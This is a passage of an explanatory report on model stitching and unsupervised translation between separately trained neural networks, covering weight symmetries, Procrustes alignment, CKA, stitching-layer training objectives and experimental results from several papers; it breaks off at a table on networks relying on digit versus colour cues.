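# Model stitching and unsupervised translation between independently trained neural networks

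## Why separately trained networks cannot read each other's internal vectors

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by computing long lists of numbers, called vectors, along the way. Two networks trained separately can do the same job equally well with vectors that have nothing visibly in common, so neither network can use the other's vectors directly. Model stitching and unsupervised translation are methods for connecting such networks. Stitching joins the early part of one network to the late part of another through a small trained map. Unsupervised translation learns a map between two collections of vectors without knowing which vector in one corresponds to which in the other.

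### Layers, representations and embeddings

A feedforward network is a chain of functions, its layers. In the notation of Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, a network with m layers is

f = f_m ∘ … ∘ f_1

which means that the input x goes into f_1, the result goes into f_2, and so on up to f_m. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of learned weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry. The representation of x at layer i is the list of numbers that comes out of the first i layers. Each entry belongs to one unit (or neuron) of the layer, so a layer of 512 units places every input at a point in a 512-dimensional latent space.

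In a language model, a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network then computes one representation per token at each layer.

An embedding model outputs a single vector, the embedding, for a whole text or image. People use these vectors for comparison: a search system embeds a query and a set of documents and returns the documents whose embeddings lie closest to the query's. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

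cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If all embeddings have length 1, the cosine is just the dot product.

### The same function with different numbers

Suppose three networks, A, B and C, each have two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with no nonlinear step for now. In network A, the hidden units compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is 2h₁ + h₂. Network B has the same hidden units in the opposite order, with the output weights swapped to match. Network C rotates A's hidden vector by about 53 degrees, to (0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂, 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂), and rotates the output weights the same way, from (2, 1) to (0.4, 2.2).

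| Input | Hidden vector in A | Hidden vector in B | Hidden vector in C | Output of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | (0.8, 4.4) | 10 |
| (1, 3) | (4, −2) | (−2, 4) | (4, 2) | 6 |

The three networks give the same output for every possible input. Yet the vector (4, 2) represents the input (3, 1) in A and the input (1, 3) in C. If C's output layer receives A's vector for (3, 1), it returns 6 instead of 10. The hidden vectors for the two inputs still have the same relation to each other in all three networks, with a cosine of 0.6.

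*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives the general rule for two-layer linear networks. For any invertible matrix Q, changing the first weight matrix from W₁ to QW₁ and the second from W₂ to W₂Q⁻¹ leaves their product unchanged, so the network computes the same function. This leaves enough freedom that Braun, Grant and Saxe could choose weights for which the hidden vectors, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly.

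Nonlinear steps remove some of this freedom. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the next layer cannot in general undo a rotation applied before it. The network's output still stays the same if its units are reordered, or if a unit's incoming weights are multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weights are divided by the same number. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a larger symmetry because their layers pass most information through a shared vector called the residual stream. Each block reads from the stream through one weight matrix and adds its result back through another. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains why rotating the stream is harmless: the input matrix can cancel the rotation before the nonlinearity, and the output matrix can restore it afterwards. The cancellation is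 exact only if the same rotation is applied across the token embeddings, all the layers and the output head (*ARO*, 2026). LayerNorm, a common normalisation step, breaks the symmetry by subtracting the mean of the entries, but a transformer that uses it can be converted to an equivalent one that uses RMSNorm, which preserves the symmetry.

Many different sets of weights give the same function, and the random seed determines which set a network ends up with by fixing its starting weights. Kornblith et al. (2019) observe in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if the starting weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent Gaussians, a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged, so the training procedure favours no particular orientation.

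In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in real transformers. They computed the rotation that best aligned the residual streams of separately trained models, and its angles were spread almost evenly around the circle, about as they would be for an arbitrary rotation. They also trained two small GPT-2-style language models from scratch and blended their weights. Blending the weights directly raised the loss (the prediction error, here on held-out test text) by as much as 4.35 above that of the original models. Reordering units and attention heads before blending reduced the increase to 1.58, and allowing a rotation of the residual stream reduced it to 0.41.

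Embedding models have the same indeterminacy at their output. Their training objectives usually depend only on distances or dot products between embeddings, so any rotation or reflection of the whole space gives the same loss, as Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) note in *When Embedding Models Meet*. They trained film embeddings on successive six-month windows of ratings from the MovieLens recommender, then searched for similar films across versions. Without alignment the search failed, even though the versions used the same model design and were trained on largely overlapping data.

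### Four classes of map

If the mismatch is a change of coordinates, some map should undo it. How much its success means depends on what kind of map it is. In order of flexibility:

- A permutation reorders the entries of a vector and does nothing else.
- An orthogonal map is a rotation or reflection. Permutations are a special case. All lengths, distances and angles survive.
- An affine map multiplies by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. It can stretch some directions, flatten others and shift the whole cloud of points, so in general neither distances nor angles survive.
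- A nonlinear map can bend the space as well. In practice it is usually a small neural network.

In 512 dimensions, an orthogonal map has 130,816 free parameters and an affine map has 262,656, while a nonlinear map can have any number. The more flexible the map is, the less we can infer about the two networks from its success, because that success may come from the map itself.

Even a linear map can fit perfectly between unrelated representations. Suppose a layer has 512 units and a researcher fits a matrix on 500 inputs. Unless the layer's 500 vectors are linearly dependent, some matrix maps them exactly onto any 500 target vectors, even random noise. Kornblith and colleagues prove a corresponding result for similarity scores. When a layer has at least as many units as there are examples, a score that does not change under any invertible linear map gives the same value for every full-rank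 representation. Testing the fitted map on new inputs guards against such meaningless fits.

Nonlinear maps raise a more serious problem, because a powerful enough map can succeed even on a network that cannot do the task. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed this for a related problem, mapping a network's internal states onto the steps of a hypothesised algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrarily powerful maps can match any network to any algorithm. They also found such maps for randomly initialised language models, on the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. Although the models could not do this task at all, overwriting parts of their hidden state changed the output as the algorithm predicted 100% of the time. As training went on, a perfect score required a less complex map,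 which suggests that researchers should report a map's complexity along with its accuracy.

Allowing too few kinds of map causes the opposite error. No permutation takes A's hidden vectors to C's, so a researcher who tried only permutations would conclude that the two networks had nothing in common internally, even though they compute the same function.

### Finding the best rotation

For orthogonal maps the best choice has an exact formula. Put the vectors of N inputs from one model side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the vectors of the same inputs from the other model, in the same order, as the columns of Y. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the Q that minimises

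‖QX − Y‖_F subject to QᵀQ = I

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Peter Schönemann published the solution in 1966. Compute the matrix YXᵀ and take its singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, which writes it as an orthogonal map, a stretch along the axes and another orthogonal map. Then discard the stretch: Q* = UVᵀ.

Expanding the square of the norm leaves only one term that depends on Q, so minimising the distance means maximising that term, the trace of ΣZ, where Z = UᵀQV. Z is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when Z is the identity, which gives Q = UVᵀ. For networks A and C above, YXᵀ has the rows (19.2, −6.4) and (25.6, 4.8). It factors into a rotation and a stretch by 32 and 8. Dropping the stretch leaves the rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is the one used to make C from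 A.

Dot products never match exactly between real models. Maystre and colleagues show that if the dot products in the two spaces differ by at most δ in root mean square, then after the best rotation the mean squared distance between matching vectors is at most √(2D)·δ, where D is the dimension. For D = 512 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.32, compared with a squared distance of 2 between two perpendicular vectors of length 1. In their film search, the rotation worked better than an unrestricted linear map, probably because it preserved the geometry of each space.

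The standard form of the method requires two spaces of the same dimension. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) adds that the method needs correspondences between the spaces, which can come from paired examples, a seed dictionary or pairs inferred from the data. Unsupervised translation tries to use only inferred pairs.

### Comparing geometry without a map

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two spaces without aligning them. Subtract the average vector from each collection, then form the table K = XᵀX of dot products between all pairs of inputs in one model and the table L = YᵀY in the other. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

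CKA(X, Y) = ‖YXᵀ‖_F² / (‖XXᵀ‖_F ‖YYᵀ‖_F)

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and can compare models with different numbers of units. Kornblith and colleagues, who brought it into wide use for neural networks, tested it on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. CKA matched a layer in one network to the corresponding layer in another network 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression. It is less dependable elsewhere. Balogh and Jelasity got about 35% for small vision transformers.

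CKA is designed to ignore rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform changes of scale. It also nearly ignores directions in which the vectors vary little, even though a later layer may depend heavily on them. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that the effect on CKA of disturbing one principal component grows with the square of that component's variance, so a direction with a tenth of the variance counts for about a hundredth as much. When units far outnumber inputs, CKA also approaches 1 even for unrelated data. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) aims to remove this bias.

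### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Comparing two models can mean asking whether their latent spaces have the same geometry, whether one model can use the other's vectors, or whether both compute in the same way. CKA and the Procrustes distance compare geometry. A stitching layer tests whether one model can use the other's vectors, which this report calls functional similarity. None of these methods shows how a model computes its answer.

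The two-unit networks show that networks can match in one of these respects and differ in another. If we keep A's hidden layer but change its output weights to (1, 0), the geometry stays the same but the answers become 4 and 4. If we instead multiply A's second hidden unit by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the function stays the same but the geometry changes, with the cosine between the two hidden vectors falling from 0.6 to −0.92. A simple linear map still makes either network's vectors usable by the other. Networks can also compute the same result in different ways. One network might add two numbers while another looks up the sum in a memorised table. Both could pass the same total to the layers that follow, and they would differ only on sums missing from the table.

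Braun and colleagues ran a version of this test, using linear regression to predict one network's hidden vectors from another's. The quality of the prediction depended mostly on which kind of solution each network had reached, and much less on whether the two implemented the same function. They also found that comparison is more meaningful between two-layer linear networks that are as robust as possible to noise in their weights. The training data completely determine the pairwise similarities between such a network's hidden vectors, so two of these networks trained on the same data can differ only by a rotation or reflection of those vectors. If ordinary training favours solutions of this kind, separate networks would tend to share a geometry, but this would be a result of training and would not follow from their doing the same task.

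### What separates one lineage from another

A model lineage is a trained base model and every model derived from it by further training, merging or copying. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, and so with its parent's coordinates. Models from different lineages don't share a starting point, and they can differ in several ways that make it harder to find a map between their internal vectors.

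Differences in initialization cause the mildest mismatch. The two GPT-2-style models of Theus and colleagues had the same design, training text and 50,257-token tokenizer, so there was little to undo beyond reordering and rotation. Different training data can change which distinctions a model draws, and a rotation cannot supply a distinction that the other model never learned. A different architecture may mean a different number of units, which rules out a square orthogonal matrix, or a different number of layers, so that it is not obvious which layers to compare.

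Differences between tokenizers cause a more practical problem. If one model splits a word into two tokens and the other keeps it whole, they represent the same sentence as lists of vectors with different lengths, and researchers must choose which positions to pair before fitting any map. Embedding models avoid this because each outputs one vector for the whole text, regardless of how its tokenizer splits it.

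## How a stitching layer joins two networks

In a stitched network, the model that supplies the early layers is the sender, f, and the one that supplies the later layers is the receiver, g. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze both networks, so that nothing that follows can change their weights.
2. Cut the sender after layer i and the receiver after layer j. Keep f_{≤i}, the sender's first i layers, and g_{>j}, everything in the receiver after layer j.
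3. Insert a stitching layer T, which turns the sender's vector at layer i into a vector of the size that the receiver's layer j+1 expects.
4. Train T alone, then test the whole chain on new inputs.

The stitched network is

g_{>j} ∘ T ∘ f_{≤i}

so an input passes through the sender's early layers, then T, then the receiver's later layers.

Researchers commonly score the stitched network in two ways. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) divides its accuracy by the receiver's to get the relative accuracy. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) subtracts the receiver's error from the stitched network's error to get the stitching penalty. If the receiver classifies 92% of test images correctly and the stitched network 89%, the relative accuracy is 96.7% and the stitching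 penalty is 3 percentage points.

Neither score depends on which images the networks get wrong. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy can disagree on as many as 20% of the images if their mistakes never overlap. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) therefore compares the predicted probabilities of the stitched network and the receiver image by image.

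### What the stitching layer is allowed to do

The stitching layer T has to be flexible enough to undo a change of coordinates, but not so flexible that it can solve the task by itself. Most researchers use an affine map and restrict it further to suit the architecture.

In a convolutional network, the representation of an image is a stack of grids called feature maps, each of which records one learned feature at every position in the image. The stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution. It takes the list of numbers at one position, a_p, and computes

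T(a)_p = W a_p + b

with the same matrix W and the same vector b at every position p. If the two networks' grids differ in size, Balogh and Jelasity first resize each feature map by interpolation. In a transformer the formula is the same, except that p now stands for a token.

Sharing W across positions keeps T small. For a layer with 64 feature maps of 32×32 positions, T has 4,160 parameters, whereas an unrestricted affine map between two such layers would have about 4.3 billion. Sharing also prevents T from moving information from one part of the image to another. Bansal and colleagues point out that shuffling the positions in a representation would leave its CKA score unchanged, because a shuffle is an orthogonal map, even though it would destroy the spatial structure that later layers depend on. A 1×1 stitch cannot undo the shuffle, so the stitching penalty would increase.

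Bansal and colleagues also tried larger convolutions, up to 9×9, between two image classifiers and found that size made almost no difference to the error. They kept the 1×1 version partly because it can merge with a neighbouring layer, so the stitched network has the same architecture as the originals.

### Two ways to train it

Task-loss matching trains T on the final output. With true labels y, the objective is

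min_T E[ ℓ( g_{>j}(T(f_{≤i}(x))), y ) ]

where E is the average over training examples and ℓ is usually cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. For each batch of images, the training program computes the loss at the output, sends the gradient back through the frozen receiver layers and adjusts only T. A second version replaces the labels with the receiver's own output probabilities:

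min_T E[ ℓ( g_{>j}(T(f_{≤i}(x))), g(x) ) ]

The first version rewards solving the task, and the second rewards imitating the receiver, including its mistakes. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both and found the results very highly correlated. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that the two can behave differently and treat them as separate methods.

Direct matching ignores the output and compares vectors at the cut:

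min_T E[ ‖ T(f_{≤i}(x)) − g_{≤j}(x) ‖² ]

Fitting the map from the sender's vectors to the receiver's is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it needs neither labels nor gradient training. The rows of a matrix A contain the sender's vectors, each with an extra 1 at the end to allow for the shift b, and the rows of B contain the receiver's vectors for the same inputs. The best map is A†B, where A† is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, equal to (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ when the columns of A are linearly independent. Balogh and Jelasity needed only 100 images because each image contributes one row per position in the feature map. With 8×8 feature maps, 100 images give 6,400 rows.

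Researchers often use both objectives, starting T from the least-squares solution and then training it on the task loss. Csiszárik and colleagues compared 50 random starting points with 50 least-squares ones. Most runs reached similar accuracy, but some random starts got stuck at poor solutions, while the least-squares starts did consistently well.

### A worked example

Suppose the sender and the receiver each have two units at the cut, and three inputs give these vectors:

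| Input | Sender vector | Receiver vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

An affine map has the form T(s) = Ws + b. Input 1 has a sender vector of zero, so b must be (1, 0). Input 2 gives the first column of W, which is (1, 2) − (1, 0) = (0, 2). Input 3 gives the second, (0, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 0). The map is therefore

T(s₁, s₂) = (1 − s₂, 2s₁)

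and for a new input with sender vector (1, 1) it predicts the receiver vector (0, 2).

T has six parameters and the first three inputs give it six numbers to match, so it was bound to fit them perfectly. Only the fourth input tests it. If the receiver's actual vector for that input is (0, 2), the prediction is right. If it is (0, 6), no affine map fits all four inputs, and the least-squares solution misses the second coordinate by 1 on each of them.

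Now suppose that the receiver's next layer uses only the second coordinate. Consider a different map:

T′(s₁, s₂) = (100s₂ − 40, 2s₁)

This map sends the first three inputs to (−40, 0), (−40, 2) and (60, 0), far from the receiver's own vectors. Its summed squared error under direct matching is 6,962, compared with 0 for T. But the second coordinate is always the same as under T, so the stitched network gives exactly the same outputs, and task-loss matching doesn't favor either map.

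Direct matching can have the opposite problem. The map (1 − s₂, 0) has a summed squared error of only 4, but it sets the one coordinate that matters to zero, so the receiver produces the same output for every input. Athanasiadis and colleagues similarly say that task-loss matching can be too forgiving and direct matching too penalising, because direct matching ignores which directions the later layers use.

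### The first stitched networks

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers to find out whether networks with different weights capture the same visual information. Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers that classifies ImageNet photographs, as the receiver. They used three networks of similar design as senders, one also trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scenes), and one on a mixture of the two. They trained each stitch with task-loss matching on ImageNet images.

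Connecting the networks without a stitch gave an error above 99%. AlexNet on its own had an error of 43%. With a trained stitch, the errors were:

| Cut after | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Mixed sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers hold generic descriptions of images, which are interchangeable between networks trained for different purposes, while the fifth layer is more specific to the task. Even the worst case, 65%, is far better than guessing at random among ImageNet's thousand classes.

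They also noticed that the two training objectives can lead to different maps. In a related experiment on AlexNet alone, they trained linear maps to compensate for turning an image upside down. From the third layer on, maps trained on the task loss gave much better classifications, while maps trained to reproduce the vectors came significantly closer to them.

### Do good networks learn alike?

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether successful networks learn similar representations. They described two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network solves its task in its own way, with internals that no other network can use. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, successful networks learn roughly the same representations, and better networks learn better versions of them.

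Their first experiment varied only the random seed. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using several architectures, including residual networks of different widths and depths. They also trained a pair of vision transformers on synthetic images of the same kind. For each pair, they built stitched networks by replacing the first layer of one network with the other's, then the first two, and so on to the end. The penalty never exceeded about 3 percentage points. The result also held for networks trained on separate sets of images.

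Bansal and colleagues call this property stitching connectivity and conjecture that it holds for almost any two networks trained with the same procedure on natural data. Theus and colleagues' blending experiments, described earlier, tested a more demanding property, because every layer of the new network mixed both parents, whereas a stitched network takes every layer except T unchanged from one parent or the other.

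In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues stitched networks trained by three self-supervised methods, SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, to a supervised network of the same architecture trained on ImageNet. A supervised network learns from labelled images, while a self-supervised network learns from images alone, for example by giving similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture. A simple classifier trained on top of the self-supervised network then predicts the labels. The penalty stayed within about 5 points at every layer. In a smaller version on CIFAR-10, the penalty was at most 3 points, although the CKA between the networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. Bansal and colleagues take this to mean that the networks differ mainly in directions that do not affect classification.

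Poor labels did little harm to the early layers. Bansal and colleagues trained some senders only to tell animals from objects, and others on labels of which 10%, 50% or 100% were random. Except when all the labels were random, the first half of each sender's layers worked as well in a standard CIFAR-10 network as that network's own first half.

The remaining experiments tested whether more data, greater width or longer training gives a better version of the same representation. The receiver was trained on 10,000 images, and the senders on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000. Early layers from the sender trained on 25,000 images improved the receiver's accuracy. Layers from wider networks improved narrower ones, but not the other way round, and layers from networks trained for longer improved a network stopped halfway through training. A symmetric score like CKA can show only that two such networks differ,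 not which has the better representation.

These experiments also showed that the middle layers benefit most from extra data. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained a network on 5,000 images, froze about half its layers (the first three and the last three) and retrained the rest on the full dataset. The retrained network came within 2 points of one trained normally.

They concluded that their results support the Anna Karenina scenario. The support is stronger for later layers than for early ones. As a control, they stitched an untrained network with random weights to a trained receiver. The penalty was high at later layers, which shows that T was not simply learning the task, but it was low at the earliest ones. Because random early layers also stitch well, a successful stitch there is weak evidence of what early layers learn in training.

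Csiszárik and colleagues independently reached a similar finding in the same year but drew a narrower conclusion. They trained pairs of networks from different random seeds in three convolutional architectures: a simple ten-layer network and a residual network, both on CIFAR-10, and a larger network that recognises 40 attributes of faces in the CelebA dataset. Task-loss matching brought the stitched residual networks close to the receiver's accuracy at most layers. The worst result, just after the first layer, was 80% relative accuracy. Wider networks stitched better. Direct matching did well at many layers but failed badly at several.

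Csiszárik and colleagues also stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on CelebA. Even at the last layer they tested, the relative accuracy was 97%. They caution that most of the face attributes are either common or rare, so always guessing the more frequent answer already gives a relative accuracy of 87.6%. The stitched network kept about three quarters of the receiver's advantage over that baseline, while stitches between two CelebA networks kept essentially all of it.

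Two more of their experiments show that accuracy and geometry are only loosely connected. In the first, they stitched a network to itself, starting with a T that changed nothing, then trained T to lower the CKA between its output and the original vectors while keeping the predictions right. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. In the second, they forced T to pass everything through only 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Task-loss matching used those dimensions better than least squares, so the directions in which the vectors vary most are not always the most useful to the receiver.

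Csiszárik and colleagues concluded that the ability to match representations is a robust property of common vision models, but they did not infer that the representations are the same. They examined the structure of T to learn in what way two representations are similar when a stitch between them works.

They also noted that a stitched network's accuracy is only a lower bound, because training may miss the best T. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* by stitching two large vision models, DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP2, which learned from images paired with text. With DINOv2 as the sender and a cut after layer 2 of 24, task-loss matching from a random start reached only 25.1% accuracy on a satellite-image task. Accuracy rose to 51.7% when they trained the same stitch first to reproduce the receiver's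 final-layer vectors and then on the task. The first attempt failed because of how they trained T, so it would have been wrong to conclude from it that the two models were incompatible.

However, their stitch was a small nonlinear network, which makes its success weaker evidence of similarity. With a linear map at the same cut, two-stage training reached only 26.1%. In the other direction, from SigLIP2 to DINOv2, the linear map reached 50.3%. After layer 22, linear and nonlinear stitches were within about 2 points of each other in both directions.

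### Stitching to build new networks

Stitching can also make networks that are useful in themselves. Developers often release a model in a few sizes, with nothing in between for a device that can run more than the small version but not the large one. *Stitchable Neural Networks* (Pan, Cai and Zhuang, 2023) fills these gaps by joining the early blocks of a smaller model to the later blocks of a larger one.

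They started from three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers with 12 blocks each. Their scheme gives 71 networks, including the three originals, that share one set of weights. They initialized each stitching layer by least squares on 100 images, then trained all the networks together for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), picking one at random at each step. A network with six blocks from the middle-sized model and six from the largest reached 81.5% accuracy on ImageNet with 11.2 billion arithmetic operations per image, while the largest model reached 81.9% with 17.6 billion. Training all 71 separately would have taken about 22 times as many epochs as the scheme did, even with the three models' original training included in the scheme's total. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 70.6% after the joint training.

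The number of possible cuts grows quickly with depth. Pan and colleagues used simple rules: join only models of neighbouring size, and match blocks at similar relative depths. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, replaced these rules with a measurement. They trained a simple classifier on the output of every block in each model, so that each block had its own set of class probabilities for an image. Then they compared blocks using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

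D(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c)

which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. Their score for a cut is the average divergence between sender block i and receiver block j, divided by the average divergence between receiver blocks j and j+1. A low score means that the two blocks already support similar predictions, or that the receiver's next block changes its input so much that it can absorb a mismatch.

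The networks chosen this way were up to 1.21 points more accurate on ImageNet than those of Pan and colleagues with the same amount of computation, or equally accurate with 1.33 times fewer operations. In one family of vision models, joining the smallest model directly to the largest worked better than going through the middle size. Using the KL score, Sanyal and colleagues identified 88.9% of the cuts used in that direct combination, compared with 5.5% using CKA.

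Mai and colleagues used stitching to save computation in systems that run several vision models side by side. The models share early layers and keep separate later ones. The researchers tested this design in a chatbot that answers questions about images using two vision models. Keeping only one separate layer for the second model added 4.3% to the computation needed to run a single vision model and gave 45% of the benefit of running both in full. Branching off after layer 14 added 39% and gave 84% of the benefit.

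Balogh and Jelasity point out that applied stitching may succeed without any underlying similarity, so a useful stitched network does not show that its parent networks had similar representations. Pan and colleagues trained the full models along with the stitches because training the stitches alone worked well for only some of the combinations. When the receiver's weights can change, the receiver can adapt to vectors that it could not have used before. Sanyal and colleagues looked for the best cuts among 1,152 possibilities in one model family, and a good result from the best few is weak evidence about the rest.

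A stitched network is sometimes useful because the two models it joins differ. On the satellite images, Mai and colleagues' stitch from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 after layer 22 reached 71.8%. To check that the extra layer was not responsible for this result, they inserted the same kind of layer into each model on its own, which gave 69.9% for DINOv2 and 68.9% for SigLIP2. If T had reproduced SigLIP2's own vectors exactly, the stitched network could have done no better than SigLIP2 with the same extra layer. Mai and colleagues suggest that a certain amount of mismatch lets the stitched network combine the strengths of both models.

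## When a working stitch does not mean the networks are alike

Most early stitching experiments joined layers at the same position in two networks of the same design. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) dropped that restriction in *Model Stitching*. They trained 16 small residual networks of ten to eighteen layers on CIFAR-10, then stitched every block of each network into every block of all 16, which gave 256 ordered pairs of networks.

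Each sender layer worked at its own relative depth in the receiver and at every earlier one, so stitches can work between layers that do different jobs. A layer halfway through the sender could feed the receiver anywhere in its first half, with accuracy near 90%. Early sender layers could not feed late receiver layers. Hernandez and colleagues found the same pattern between ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34. Networks with random weights gave low accuracy at most of the cuts, so the stitches were not solving the task by themselves.

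Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. The receiver may need only the information that decides the class, which a late sender layer still holds. Or, in what they called the hacking hypothesis, the stitch may produce vectors unlike any that the receiver normally computes but which happen to give the right answers. They tested this second explanation by measuring how far the stitched vectors were from the receiver's own. Stitches trained on the task usually produced more distant vectors than stitches trained by direct matching, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than they had predicted, and they did not reach a firm conclusion.

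### Vectors that the receiver never produces

Balogh and Jelasity found stronger evidence for something like hacking. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, then ran two checks on several similarity measures. A layer should be most similar to itself within one network, and to the layer at the same position in another network of the same design. The table shows how often each measure picked the right layer.

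| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNets, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% for the transformers, which have twelve. Task-loss matching did barely better than chance between transformers. Its failure within a single network is stranger, because training began from the direct-matching solution. When a layer is stitched to itself, that solution is the identity map, so the stitched network was identical to the original until training changed it.

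This check slightly exaggerates the problem. Many distant layers reach almost full relative accuracy, so tiny differences can decide which layer comes first. The low percentages mean that the scores are too close to distinguish the layers, not that a wrong layer scores far above the right one.

Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is that task-loss matching feeds the receiver out-of-distribution vectors, meaning vectors unlike those it computes for real images. To test this, they trained a separate detector for each receiver layer. The detector is itself a classifier, trained on the receiver's own vectors for CIFAR-10 images. From its class scores z_c they computed an energy,

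E = −log Σ_c exp(z_c)

which is low when at least one class score is high. They then tuned the detector on vectors from unrelated images, so that familiar vectors got low energies and unfamiliar ones got high energies.

They then used the detectors to compare stitched vectors with the receiver's own. They measured the difference by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stitched vector has a higher energy than a randomly chosen native one. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two kinds completely. Most task-loss stitches had an AUROC near 1 while their accuracy stayed high. The exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. With direct matching, accuracy was high only when the detector rated the stitched vectors as normal.

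An unusual vector can still be correct, as the map T′ in the earlier worked example illustrates. So the detectors show that high accuracy does not require the receiver's normal vectors, but not how the unusual vectors lead to correct answers.

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, scored by the accuracy of the stitched network. In one test, they removed more and more dimensions from a layer and checked whether the similarity score fell along with the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the layer's vectors. Across two architectures and three datasets, the rank correlation between the score and the classifier's accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.92 for direct matching and between 0.63 and 0.90 for CKA. All the networks were image classifiers, and Balogh and Jelasity say it is unclear how general the problems with task-loss matching are.

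*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) shows how little a stitch needs to work. Grant trained small recurrent networks to read between 1 and 20 items and then output the same number of tokens. These networks carry one hidden vector from token to token. Experiments that swapped parts of this vector could compress the behaviour into about four dimensions, but no fewer without losing accuracy. A stitch that passed only two dimensions still worked almost perfectly. Because a stitch replaces the receiver's whole vector, it only has to produce one adequate vector for each outcome and doesn't have to reproduce the natural variation around it. It can also use directions in the sender's vector that don't affect the sender's own output.

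Grant's alternative to stitching learns one rotation for each network. The rotation separates the part of the vector that affects behaviour from the rest, so that the experimenter can swap only that part. The swaps must work in both directions and between two runs of the same network. When Grant compared a recurrent network with a transformer on the counting task, the two looked more similar by CKA than by the swaps. The transformer recomputes the count from earlier tokens at every step, so changing its hidden vector doesn't change the count the way it does in the recurrent network. The method cannot guarantee that a swap leaves out all irrelevant activity, and most of Grant's evidence comes from small networks on simple tasks.

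### Networks that rely on different cues

The most direct challenge to stitching comes from Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They built networks that were known to rely on different information and tried to stitch them together. Their images were handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, in four versions:

- In the correlated set, each digit always has the same background colour, so either cue gives the answer.
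- In the digit set, the colour is random and the label is the digit.
- In the colour set, the digit is random and the label is the colour.
- In the colour-only set, there is no digit at all.

They trained ResNet-18s on each set. Then they trained and tested the stitches on the correlated set, which a network can solve by either cue. They counted two networks as compatible if the stitched network was at least as accurate as the receiver alone. These are the accuracies on correlated images for a cut before the first residual block:

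| Network trained on | Alone | Sending to the digit network | Receiving from the digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated set | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit set | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour set | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour-only set | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

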